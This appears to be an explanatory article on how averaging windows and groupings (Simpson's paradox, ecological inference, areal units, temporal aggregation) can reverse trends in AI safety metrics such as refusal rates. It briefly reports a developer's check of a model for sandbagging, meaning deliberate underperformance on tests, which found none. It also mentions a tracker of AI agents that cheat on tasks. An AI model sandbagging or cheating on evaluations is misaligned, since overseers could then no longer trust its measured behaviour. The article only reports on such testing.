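# Can the choice of averaging window or grouping reverse a trend in AI safety metrics?

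## What does it mean for averaging to reverse a relation?

Developers and outside testers of AI language models (programs that write text in reply to a typed request, or prompt) track unsafe behaviour with safety metrics, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses or the share of its replies that break the developer's rules. The published figure is usually an average over prompts, days of use, or successive versions of one model. Averaging loses detail, and it can also reverse a comparison, so that a change that made a model safer on every kind of prompt appears to have made it less safe overall.

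The following table shows a hypothetical example. A tester counts how often two models break the rules on ordinary prompts and on adversarial prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving.

| | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |
| New model | 1 of 100 (1%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |

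The new model does better than the old one on both ordinary and adversarial prompts, yet its overall rate is nearly four times as high. Each total is an average of the two rates beside it, weighted by the share of each kind of prompt. That gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% for the old model and 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1% for the new one. The new model's total is higher because 90% of its prompts were adversarial, compared with 10% of the old model's, and both models do worse on adversarial prompts.

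The unit of observation is the smallest thing the tester measures separately, which here is a single reply. Grouping is how the tester sorts the units before averaging them. Here the groups are types of prompt, but they could also be model families or products. The mix, or composition, is the share of each group in an average, which is 90 to 10 for the old model and 10 to 90 for the new one. A sign reversal occurs when a relation is positive at one level of averaging and negative at another. In this example, the new model breaks the rules less often than the old one on each type of prompt but more often overall.

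Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over many small steps, and they save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. An averaging window is the stretch of training steps or calendar time over which someone combines values into one figure. If the tester had collected the old model's thousand replies during January and the new model's during February, each total would have a window of one month.

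The choice of grouping or window can reverse a trend through arithmetic alone, under conditions that can be written down. Checking whether a reversal has happened in a published report requires the counts behind it. Researchers have published AI safety results whose sign differs between groups, but nobody seems to have published a case in which lengthening the window, with nothing else changed, reversed a safety metric.

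### When a reversal is possible

*Simpson's Paradox* (Sprenger and Weinberger, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the conditions under which combining groups can reverse a comparison. The mix of groups has to differ between the two sides. If both models face the same mix, their group rates are weighted identically, so a model with the lower rate in every group must also have the lower overall rate.

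A reversal also requires the two models' ranges of rates to overlap. A model's total always lies between the rates for its best and worst groups, so the old model's total must be between 2% and 30% and the new model's between 1% and 20%. These ranges overlap, and whenever they do, some choice of group sizes will produce a reversal. If the new model had broken the rules on only 1.5% of adversarial prompts, its total would have stayed below 2% under any mix of prompts, and no reversal could have occurred.

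The mix need not be anything like as lopsided as in the constructed table. Keep all four rates and the old model's mix as they are, and vary only the share of adversarial prompts that the new model receives:

| Adversarial share of the new model's prompts | New model's total | Compared with the old model's 4.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 1.9 points better |
| 15% | 3.85% | 0.95 points better |
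| 20% | 4.8% | no difference |
| 30% | 6.7% | 1.9 points worse |
| 90% | 18.1% | 13.3 points worse |

Anything above one adversarial prompt in five is enough to make the better model look worse.

Real data outside AI show the same pattern. In early Covid-19 figures that Sprenger and Weinberger cite, a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, although the share was larger in China within every age group. Average verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, while the average fell within every band of school grades. Their baseball example is perhaps the closest to the two models. Batters seem to strike out more often than they used to, even though they have improved against difficult pitches and are as good as ever against easier ones. A higher proportion of difficult pitches would explain the increase.

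Sprenger and Weinberger report simulations by the statisticians Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman that put the probability of a reversal at 3% or less for tables filled at random, though they note that this figure depends on the sampling assumptions. The low figure is probably not much comfort for safety testing, because testers look for harder prompts as models improve, which shifts the mix in one direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, says the company introduced a set of difficult conversations because scores on its older set were close to the ceiling. In its earlier card for GPT-5, OpenAI had told readers to expect lower scores on the new set because it was harder. Anyone who joined the old series to the new one would see a decline caused by the harder prompts.

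OpenAI guards against this by running the older models on the same evaluation and warning that scores from outside the table are generally not comparable with those in it.

### Simpson's paradox, mixed signs and changes of size

In Simpson's paradox, a relation has one sign in every subgroup and the opposite sign in the combined data, as in the two-model table. The name comes from a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson. In his milder example, a treatment had a higher success rate than no treatment among men (about 61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%), but both rates were 50% overall. This corresponds to the 20% row above. Sprenger and Weinberger also count a relation that disappears in the combined data as an "association reversal", so their definition is slightly wider than a reader worried about a reversed trend needs.

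The definition also applies to measures other than percentages and to more than two models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), a study of how language models perform when they reason for longer, includes a constructed data set of students' hours of study and grades. The correlation between the two, on a scale from −1 to +1, is +0.63 over all students but about −0.96 within each subgroup. The same pattern could occur in a safety metric, for example between training steps and a refusal score.

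Averaging can also change the size of a difference without reversing it, which matters less. In the 15% row, the new model is 1 point better on ordinary prompts and 10 points better on adversarial ones, but only 0.95 points better overall. The combined gap has the same sign as the gap in each group but is smaller than either. Statisticians call this the amalgamation paradox. Sprenger and Weinberger show that every association reversal is also an amalgamation paradox, but the converse is false. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) instead treats amalgamation as a special case of reversal. The 15% row is a counterexample because it shows an amalgamation paradox without a reversal.

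In AI testing, averaging choices commonly change the size of a result, which is a more ordinary effect than reversing it. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks (standard test sets) across five model families and thinned out overrepresented topics in each. Total scores shifted substantially on benchmarks where performance was uneven across topics. These shifts alone do not show that any two models swapped order.

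Mixed signs are a relation that is positive in some subgroups and negative in others. This is weaker than Simpson's paradox, since the subgroups don't agree among themselves in the first place, and a real example is easy to find. On OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, the score is the share of replies that did not break the relevant content policy. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the newer family, it moved as follows:

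| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 94.0% | 93.4% | worse |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 98.7% | 98.7% | unchanged |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 96.2% | better |
| Hate | 100.0% | 98.2% | worse |
| Self-harm | 91.7% | 94.5% | better |
| Gore | 80.0% | 70.8% | worse |
| Sexual | 94.4% | 94.8% | better |
| Sexual, involving minors | 93.8% | 97.3% | better |

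Whether the newer model looks safer depends on how the eight categories are weighted. With equal weights, the average falls from 93.1% to 93.0%. Without gore, the average of the remaining seven rises from 95.0% to 96.2%. These averages are calculated from the published scores, as OpenAI gives no total for this table. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of prompts per category, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. It interprets the results as showing that the new models perform much like their predecessors except on gore.

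Both models answered the same prompts here, so Simpson's paradox cannot occur. But if one model leads in some categories and trails in others, the overall result can still favor either model, depending on the mix of categories used for both. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) finds that the ranking of models varies with the composition of the test set. This must have the same cause, because a model that beat another in every category would stay ahead under any weighting applied to both.

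Even a single category may change direction when the prompts behind it change. OpenAI also estimated how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in everyday use by having it write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations. On that roughly representative traffic, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, whereas the model's score for sexual content on the difficult set had improved by 0.4 points. OpenAI's statistical test flagged the increase at the 10% level, without a correction for the number of categories tested. The small improvement on the difficult set could well be chance, so this is at most a hint of a reversal.

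Writers do not always distinguish these cases. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses "Simpson's Paradox" for harm that appears in some contexts but not in the total. According to Dong, Cai and Zhao, the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "paradox" more narrowly, for cases accompanied by a causal explanation, and calls the rest "Simpson's reversal". In Pearl's usage, the two-model table would be only a reversal until someone explained why the new model received the harder prompts. That explanation also affects which of the two totals to believe.

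### Where the averaging happens

Much of safety measurement starts from a refusal rate, which Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) defines as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines the refusal rate with the rate at which the model complies with harmless requests. Its index gives refusals more weight and draws on five evaluations. One published number can therefore contain several layers of averaging before anyone plots it against time.

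An average may combine several checkpoints of a training run. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the developer Anthropic's account of a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic randomly drew 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture of two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual training to refuse. A pooled refusal rate would depend on how many transcripts each version contributed, so it could change with those shares even if every version behaved as before. Anthropic used the sample to look for suspicious cases and found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6, so the mixture did no evident harm there.

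Averaging over a period of deployment can also reverse a relation. Suppose a provider logs the share of replies that break its rules each day but publishes one figure a month. The averaging window is then a month, and users may make different requests at the end of it than at the start. OpenAI similarly gave one rate for a whole body of traffic when it forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. Trends over time also need more care than a table of groups. Sprenger and Weinberger point out in *Notes to Simpson’s Paradox* that factors that change systematically with time call for separate statistical methods.

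The most familiar averages are taken over batches of evaluation items. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the share of runs in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Two agents with the same mean could cheat in different scenarios. xAI (2026) breaks results down by type of prompt in its model card for Grok 4.20. For one configuration, the rate of rule-breaking is 0.00 on plain harmful queries, 0.01 when the user adds a jailbreak (wording designed to get past the model's refusals), and 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents. The pooled rate could be almost anywhere between 0.00 and 0.30, depending on how many prompts of each type were included.

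## How can grouping reverse a relation, and can averages be undone?

Many claims about safety concern something that varies by degree, such as how much safety training a model has had. The relation is then the slope of the straight line that best fits the data, which is the change in the safety metric that goes with one more unit of training. Once a tester sorts the models into groups, there are three slopes. The pooled slope is fitted to all the models, ignoring the groups. The within-group slope compares each model only with others in its own group, and the between-group slope compares the group averages. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two, so anyone who knows the weights can work out when its sign will change.

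### How the pooled slope splits in two

This example uses nine hypothetical models in three families, where models in the same family share a design. Each pair of numbers below gives a model's safety training in thousands of steps, then its harmful replies per hundred prompts.

| Family | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Family average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
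| B | (4, 7) | (5, 6) | (6, 5) | (5, 6) |
| C | (7, 10) | (8, 9) | (9, 8) | (8, 9) |

Within every family, models have one fewer harmful reply for each extra thousand steps, so the within-group slope is −1. Across the family averages, harmful replies instead rise by one per thousand steps, giving a between-group slope of +1. A line through all nine models has a slope of +0.8. Someone who plotted the models without their family names would probably conclude that safety training increases harmful replies.

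The line is the least-squares line, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Its slope is Sxy divided by Sxx. Each model has a training deviation, which is its amount of training minus the average, and a harm deviation, which is its number of harmful replies minus the average. Sxx is the sum of the squared training deviations, and Sxy is the sum of each model's training deviation times its harm deviation.

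A model's distance from the overall average equals its distance from its family's average plus the family's distance from the overall average. When one multiplies this out, the cross terms vanish, because the distances from a family's own average add up to zero. Both sums therefore split into a part between families and a part within them. Reynolds (1998), in *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, gives the same split for the covariance, which is Sxy divided by the number of observations. Dividing the split Sxy by the split Sxx gives

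pooled slope = w × between-group slope + (1 − w) × within-group slope

where w is the share of the variance of the explanatory variable (here, training) that lies between groups. For the nine models Sxx is 60, of which 54 lies between families and 6 within them. So w is 0.9, and the pooled slope is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

The pooled slope takes the sign of the family averages because the families differ so much in how much training they had. If the families move closer together while everything inside them stays the same, the sign changes:

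| Gap in training between neighbouring family averages | w | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 thousand steps | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| 2 thousand steps | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 1 thousand steps | 0.5 | 0 |
| 500 steps | 0.2 | −0.6 |

With slopes of +1 and −1, the pooled slope changes sign at w = 0.5. In general, the pooled slope has the same sign as the between-group slope when w times the size of the between-group slope exceeds (1 − w) times the size of the within-group slope. At w = 0.9, a between-group slope a ninth as steep as the within-group slope cancels it. The two-model table fits the same formula if the old model counts as 0 and the new one as 1. There, w is 0.64, the between-group slope is +23.9 percentage points, the within-group slope is −5.5 points, and the pooled difference is +13.3 points.

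This pattern across families can arise from ordinary decisions. A developer might well give the most safety training to the families that start out producing the most harmful replies, much as hospitals give the most treatment to the sickest patients.

The within-group slope is itself an average over families, so it can hide differences in sign. If family C's slope were +1 while A's and B's stayed at −1, the within-group slope would be −1/3, and a reader could not tell from that figure alone that one family had a positive slope.

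The result for the nine models also depends on how the tester groups them. Suppose the tester sorts them by size into groups of three small, three medium and three large models. The group averages are now (4, 7), (5, 6) and (6, 5).

| Grouping | Within-group slope | Between-group slope | w | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By family | −1 | +1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| By size | +1 | −1 | 0.1 | +0.8 |

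Every sign has reversed except that of the pooled slope, which uses the individual models and so cannot depend on the grouping. A report with one average per family would show harmful replies rising with training, while one with one average per size would show them falling, even though both would use the same nine models and correct arithmetic.

### Birthplace and illiteracy in 1930

The best-known real example comes from the 1930 United States census. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson objected to his colleagues' habit of using figures for areas to study individuals when they had no individual data. For example, they would correlate the percentage of immigrants in each district with its crime rate, then draw conclusions about immigrants. A correlation between group averages or percentages is called an "ecological" correlation,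 and drawing conclusions about individuals from such figures is called ecological inference.

The census had also counted individuals, so Robinson could compare the two levels. Among people aged ten or over, 9.9% of foreign-born residents could not read and write (1.304 million of 13.217 million), compared with 3.1% of the native-born (2.614 million of 84.055 million). Immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate, even though areas with more immigrants had less illiteracy.

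| | Birthplace (foreign-born) and illiteracy | Race (Black) and illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | +0.118 | +0.203 |
| 48 states | −0.526 | +0.773 |
| Nine census divisions | −0.619 | +0.946 |

The usual explanation is that immigrants settled in states where the native-born were unusually literate. Manfred Te Grotenhuis and colleagues found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data for the birthplace correlation. Their corrected figure is −0.46, which is still negative.

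In the birthplace column, the relation has one sign across individuals and the opposite sign across area averages. This reversal differs from that of the nine models, where the pooled data had the same sign as the averages. Here the pooled data have the same sign as the relation within areas, and w explains why. No census division in Robinson's chart was more than 30% foreign-born. Given a national share of 13.6%, at most about 19% of the variance in birthplace lay between divisions, so the relation within divisions, which averaging by area discards, carried at least 81% of the weight.

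Robinson gives a similar formula for correlations. It can be rearranged to express the correlation among individuals as a weighted sum of the correlation among area averages (the ecological correlation) and the correlation within areas. The weights depend on how strongly each variable clusters by area. Robinson used the formula to explain why the values in both columns grow in size when 48 states are merged into nine divisions. Merging makes each area more mixed, which raises the correlation within areas and so lowers the ecological correlation. But merging also weakens the clustering, which raises the ecological correlation, and Robinson judged this second effect to be stronger.

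He also claimed that the correlation within areas is never larger than the correlation in the whole population, and concluded that ecological correlations will normally exceed individual ones in size. His own birthplace figures contradict the claim. The area averages lower the correlation in the whole population, which is still +0.118, so the correlation within areas must be higher than that. His narrower conclusion, that one cannot substitute a correlation among averages for one among individuals, holds up better, because the area totals determine only the correlation among averages.

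### Redrawing the boundaries

States and census divisions existed before anyone used them to calculate correlations, but other boundaries are more a matter of choice. A correlation can change with the boundaries chosen, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. According to Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, C. E. Gehlke and Katherine Biehl had noticed parts of the problem in 1934, but the name dates from 1979, when Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor set out to measure how far a correlation moves when the boundaries are redrawn. Geographers distinguish a scale effect, from using fewer and larger areas, and a zoning effect, from drawing the same number of areas differently. Sorting the nine models by size instead of by family produced a pure zoning effect, because there were three groups each time.

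Across the 99 counties of Iowa, Openshaw and Taylor found a correlation of 0.3466 between the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote and the share of elderly residents. They then merged the counties at random into fewer, larger regions and recomputed the correlation, repeating this 10,000 times. According to Reynolds, the typical correlation stayed at or near the original value, but the spread around it grew as the number of regions fell.

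Reynolds repeated the exercise with synthetic data on the Iowa county map. The synthetic variables started with the same correlation as the real ones, and neighbouring counties resembled each other to a similar degree. At each level the program made 1,000 random mergers. The following figures are for one pair of variables, which Reynolds picked because its extremes were among the widest.

| Regions | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
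|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (no merging) | 0.35 | – | – |
| 45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.28 | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −0.54 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.22 | −0.76 | 0.90 |

With 30 or more regions, none of the 1,000 mergers reversed the sign of the correlation. With ten, the correlation could take almost any value. Reynolds found that the results at each level closely followed a bell curve, so we can estimate that the sign flips in about one merger in 700 at 25 regions, one in 14 at 15, and one in five at ten. The average correlation also shrinks as the regions grow, which is further evidence against Robinson's rule that merging inflates correlations. Reynolds concluded that the direction of the change is very hard to predict without knowing how the values are arranged on the map.

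Random merging and Robinson's states therefore produce reversals in different ways. A random grouping is unrelated to the variables, so its averages tend to repeat the relation among individuals, with a lot of noise when there are few groups. States reversed the birthplace correlation because people had sorted themselves into states in a way that was tied to literacy. Model families and prompt categories are surely more like states than like random mergers, since developers choose training, tests and products with the family in mind. There are also few of them, so a chart with one point for each of six model families is open to both kinds of reversal. An analyst who tries several groupings before choosing one is in effect drawing many times from the bottom row of the table.

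Political scientists still run into the problem. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, use simulations to show that regression results are inconsistent across sets of boundaries, in both randomly generated and real data.

The political scientist Gary King thinks geographers have misdiagnosed the problem. In *Why context should not count* (1996), he grants that correlations "change sign and vary wildly in magnitude" when analysts regroup their data, but he blames the choice of statistic. Some statistics do not depend on the boundaries. A country's population is the same however one divides it into districts. So is a party's national vote share, provided that voters don't change their behaviour when the lines move, but the average of its district shares depends on the lines. The same distinction applies to safety metrics. The old model in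 the two-model table broke the rules in 4.8% of all replies. Relabelling the prompts can't change that rate, but it can change the simple average of the model's two group rates, which is 16%.

King adds that insensitivity to boundaries isn't always desirable. Elections take place in districts, so a statistic that leaves out districts won't capture their effect. He also concedes that suitable statistics may be harder to derive for relations between variables. The pooled slope of +0.8 met his requirement but had the opposite sign to the slope in every family. A statistic can therefore be stable under regrouping and still mislead someone who wants to know what training does within a family.

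### What the totals of a batch allow

Readers often have only totals, not individual records. Suppose a developer tests models in batches and publishes two figures for one batch: 60% of the runs used a new training recipe, and 30% of all runs failed a safety check. A reader wants to know which recipe failed more often.

Call the failure rate of the new recipe n and that of the old one o. Whatever they are, they must satisfy

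0.6 × n + 0.4 × o = 0.3

In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out, in answer to Robinson, that such totals limit the unknown rates even though they don't determine them. The limits follow from arithmetic alone and require no assumptions. In the batch of 100 runs, 60 used the new recipe, 40 used the old one, and 30 failed. If every failure came from the new recipe, its failure rate was 30 out of 60, or 50%, and the old recipe's was zero. If every failure came from the old recipe, its failure rate was 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the new recipe's was zero. So the new recipe's failure rate is between 0 and 50%, and the old recipe's is between 0 and 75%.

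For any share x of new-recipe runs and any overall failure rate t, the bounds are:

| | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 0 or (t − (1 − x)) / x, whichever is larger | 1 or t / x, whichever is smaller |
| Old recipe | 0 or (t − x) / (1 − x), whichever is larger | 1 or t / (1 − x), whichever is smaller |

Raising one rate also lowers the other, because each failure assigned to the new recipe is one fewer for the old. The new rate minus the old rate can be anywhere from −75 to +50 percentage points.

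That range always includes zero, because equal failure rates fit the totals of any batch. If both recipes failed at the overall rate t, the batch total would be x × t + (1 − x) × t = t for any share x. If the batch contains both recipes and some but not all of its runs failed, one can also start from equal rates, shift a few failures from either recipe to the other, and still match the totals. The bounds alone therefore cannot show which recipe did worse within a batch.

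The bounds can be informative about the size of a rate. In a batch where 95% of runs used the new recipe and 30% of all runs failed, the new recipe's failure rate must lie between 26% and 32%, though the old recipe's could be anything from 0 to 100%. Bounds are tight for a kind of run that makes up nearly all of a batch. Robinson's national totals are an intermediate case. From the totals alone, illiteracy could have been anywhere from 0 to 29.6% among the foreign-born and from 0 to 4.7% among the native-born. The true rates, 9.9% and 3.1%, fall within these bounds, but so do many pairs in which the native-born rate is higher.

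With several lopsided batches, the bounds can settle the overall comparison and still leave the comparison within batches open. Imagine two batches of 100 runs. In batch A, 95 runs used the new recipe, 5 used the old one, and 10 failed. In batch B, 5 runs used the new recipe, 95 used the old one, and 40 failed. Over both batches, the new recipe must have failed in 5 to 15 of its 100 runs, and the old one in 35 to 45. The new recipe certainly has the lower overall rate. But the same totals fit the following counts:

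| | Batch A | Batch B | Both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 10 of 95 (10.5%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Old recipe | 0 of 5 (0%) | 35 of 95 (36.8%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

Here the new recipe is worse in each batch but better overall, which is Simpson's paradox. The counts are rather contrived and seem unlikely, with all five rare runs failing in batch B and none in batch A, but they are consistent with the published totals.

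### Goodman's regression

To get a single answer instead of a range, one has to assume something. The statistician Leo Goodman proposed the standard assumption in 1953: each kind of unit has the same rate in every group. For the recipes, this means that n and o don't change from batch to batch. The bookkeeping equation for a batch with share x of new-recipe runs then becomes

failure rate of the batch = o + (n − o) × x

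which is a straight line. The analyst plots each batch's failure rate against its share of new-recipe runs and fits a line. Where the line meets x = 0, it gives the failure rate of a batch with only old-recipe runs, and where it meets x = 1, the rate of a batch with only new-recipe runs. The slope is the estimated difference between the recipes.

That slope is the between-group slope, meaning the slope among batch averages. The match is exact if the analyst weights batches by size. Under Goodman's assumption, the between-group slope equals the within-group slope. If the assumption is false, the two can differ in sign, as they did for the three model families. In a constructed example where the assumption is false, the new recipe is better by 10 points in each of three batches, but the developer used it most in the batches with the hardest tasks.

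| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | All batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 2 of 20 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 57 of 150 (38%) |
| Old recipe | 16 of 80 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 150 (32%) |
| All runs | 18 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 105 of 300 (35%) |

An analyst who has only the bottom row and the recipe shares sees failure rates of 18%, 35% and 52% at shares of 20%, 50% and 80%. From these, Goodman's regression gives estimated failure rates of 6.7% for the old recipe and 63.3% for the new one, a deterioration of nearly 57 points where there was actually an improvement of 10. The slope decomposition reconciles these figures with the overall rates of 38% and 32%. With w = 0.24, the weighted sum 0.24 × 56.7 + 0.76 × (−10) equals the 6-point difference between them.

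King argues that the averages alone are enough to test whether the rates are constant. The bookkeeping equation has no error term, so if the rates were constant, every batch would fall exactly on the line, and any scatter must come from rates that vary. He illustrates this with voter turnout in the precincts of an Ohio state district, plotted against the Black share of the voting-age population. The precincts scatter, so turnout rates varied between them.

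The test can detect varying rates but can't rule them out, so King's claim that aggregate data decide the matter with certainty in every data set goes too far. The three batches above lie exactly on a straight line although neither recipe's rate is constant. Both rates rise in step with the share of new-recipe runs, and that kind of variation produces neither a bend nor scatter. The bounds don't reveal the error either, since constant rates of 6.7% and 63.3% would reproduce all three batch totals exactly.

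Sometimes the regression's error is visible, because its estimates can fall below 0% or above 100%. If the batches had failed at 5%, 35% and 65%, the estimated failure rate of the old recipe would have been −15%.

Grouped data also magnify small biases. Stoker (2012), in *Choosing and Combining Units*, a set of lecture slides on research methods, quotes the political scientists Christopher Achen and Phillips Shively to explain why. Averaging removes most of the variation among individuals, so a bias that is negligible in individual data can dominate what is left. In terms of the decomposition, averaging discards the within-group part and leaves only the differences between groups. A group's average may also have an effect of its own. In Stoker's example, a person's own income and the average income of their state can both influence their politics. Stoker warns that an analysis of averages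 blends the two effects and gets both wrong unless they happen to be equal.

Averages may be less informative than individual data even when they don't reverse a relation. Stoker gives an illustration that she calls half-baked. In data on about 1,500 individuals, turnout was 7.4 points higher where voter registration was easy. In averages for 35 states, the difference was 3.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

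### King's method and its critics

King's 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combined Goodman's approach with the bounds of Duncan and Davis. Each batch's totals confine its two failure rates to a line segment. For the batch with 60% new-recipe runs and 30% failures, one end of the segment is 0% for the new recipe and 75% for the old, and the other is 50% for the new and 0% for the old. King let the rates vary from batch to batch but assumed the pairs of rates come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%. The method estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from all the segments together, then uses the distribution to estimate which part of each segment is most plausible. Unlike Goodman's, King's estimates cannot fall outside the possible range, and each comes with a measure of its uncertainty.

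King's basic model still assumes that the rates are unrelated to the share of each kind of unit in the batch. The three batches break that assumption, since the rates rise with the share of new-recipe runs. Because one constant pair of rates fits all three totals exactly, the model would probably give an answer close to Goodman's. An extended version lets the analyst add information about the groups, which could help if someone had recorded how hard each batch's tasks were. *Iff the Assumption Fits…*, a 1998 comment on the book, finds that the basic assumptions are often inappropriate for aggregate data, and that the extended version can correct for some of this but is difficult to apply in most cases.

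The statistician David Freedman and three colleagues were harsher in their 1998 review of the book. They tested the method on data for which they knew the right answers. They reported that its estimates were sometimes far from the truth, that its statements of uncertainty were unreliable whenever the assumptions failed, and that its diagnostics could not tell the successes from the failures. The last problem is the most serious for a practical user, because a method that fails on some data is tolerable if it gives a warning. The three batches show that a warning may be impossible, because the totals look exactly as they would if the assumption were true.

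Freedman's group also compared King's method with Goodman's regression, which gave similar estimates, and with a rival of their own, the neighbourhood model, which did better on their test data. They had developed the rival in connection with a voting-rights suit against Los Angeles County, for whose lawyers they had worked as consultants. The neighbourhood model assumes that everyone in an area behaves alike, whatever group they belong to. Applied to the recipes, it gives both of them a batch's overall failure rate, which is the solution that always fits. Any difference between the recipes then comes from the mix of batches. On the three constructed batches it gives:

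| | New recipe | Old recipe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates over all runs | 38% | 32% | +6 points |
| Neighbourhood model | 41.8% | 28.2% | +13.6 points |
| Goodman's regression | 63.3% | 6.7% | +56.7 points |

The neighbourhood model comes closer to the overall rates, but only because the differences in this example are large between batches and modest within them. It assumes the difference within a batch is zero, when it is actually −10 points. McCue, in an account of the dispute, objects that it is an allocation rule and not a statistical model. The objection is fair, but it is still a problem for the more sophisticated model that a crude rule beats it on known data.

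King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999) that some of the issues raised were interesting but that the reviewers had misrepresented others. Freedman's group answered that his objections had little substance. King later responded to the geographer Luc Anselin and the political scientist Wendy Tam Cho in *Isolating Spatial Autocorrelation, Aggregation Bias, and Distributional Violations in Ecological Inference*, where he maintained that their simulations were invalid because they left out the information in the bounds. He has a point, since the bounds are certain and should not be ignored. But the bounds always allow for equal rates within a batch, so anything an estimate implies about the sign of the difference there must come from its assumptions. Freedman's criticism of those assumptions seems right.

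This literature developed because researchers could not get individual records. A secret ballot hides how each person voted, and Robinson's colleagues had no data on individuals. But a developer who reports that 60% of runs used a new recipe and 30% failed has a log of every run. If the developer also reported how many failures in each batch came from the new recipe, readers could subtract that count from the total to get the remaining failures, with no need for bounds, regression or dispute over the split.

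## How can the length of the averaging window reverse a relation?

A person's heart beats faster during exercise, but someone who takes up regular exercise usually has a lower average heart rate a few months later. The same records may therefore show a positive relation between exercise and heart rate when both are averaged over minutes, and a negative one when they are averaged over months.

The decomposition into within-group and between-group slopes applies here too, with each window as a group of neighbouring steps or days. Unlike model families, steps and days have an order, which determines which movements an average keeps and which it cancels.

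### What an average keeps

Averaging cancels movements that go up and down within a window and keeps those that last longer. In engineering terms it is a low-pass filter, because low frequencies (slow movements) pass through it. The economists Jacobson, Matthes and Walker (2023), in *Temporal Aggregation Bias and Monetary Policy Transmission*, give the formula for a regular wave. If ω is 2π divided by the number of steps in one cycle, then averaging over m steps leaves this share of the wave's variance:

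(1 − cos(mω)) / (m² × (1 − cos ω))

For a window of 30 days, the formula gives:

| Length of one cycle | Share of variance left |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.4% |
| 30 days | 0% |
| 60 days | 41% |
| 120 days | 81% |
| 365 days | 98% |

A 30-day average removes a 30-day wave because every window contains exactly one full cycle. It reduces the variance of random fluctuations that are independent from day to day to 1/30 of its original value.

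When an analyst averages two variables over the same windows, the same shares apply to their joint movement. Averaging changes how much each speed of movement counts towards the overall slope, but not how the two variables relate at any one speed.

### A slope that changes sign

Suppose a developer records the amount of safety data, X, and the score on a refusal test, Y, at every step of a training run. X is the sum of a slow part, which has variance 1 and stays constant within each window, and a fast part, which has variance 3 and takes a new random value at every step. Y equals the slow part minus the fast part, so a sustained increase in safety data raises the score, while a one-step surge lowers it.

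The slow part adds 1 to the covariance of X and Y and the fast part subtracts 3, while the variance of X is 1 + 3. Step by step, the slope (covariance over variance) is therefore −2/4, or −0.5. Averaging over m steps leaves the slow part alone and divides the variance of the fast part by m, which gives

slope = (1 − 3/m) / (1 + 3/m) = (m − 3) / (m + 3)

| Steps in the window (m) | Slope |
|---|---|
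| 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.33 |
| 12 | +0.6 |
| 30 | +0.82 |

A developer who plotted single steps would conclude that safety data lowers the refusal score, but one who plotted averages of twelve steps would conclude that it raises it.

More generally, let Y change by +a for each unit of the slow part and by −b for each unit of the fast part, and call the variances of the two parts V(slow) and V(fast). The slope is zero when

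m = (b × V(fast)) / (a × V(slow))

Windows shorter than the crossing point show the sign of the fast relation, and longer windows show the sign of the slow one. If the crossing point is below 1, even the unaveraged data have the sign of the slow relation, so lengthening the window cannot reverse it. A reversal therefore requires the fast part to dominate the raw data, either because it varies a lot or because Y responds to it strongly.

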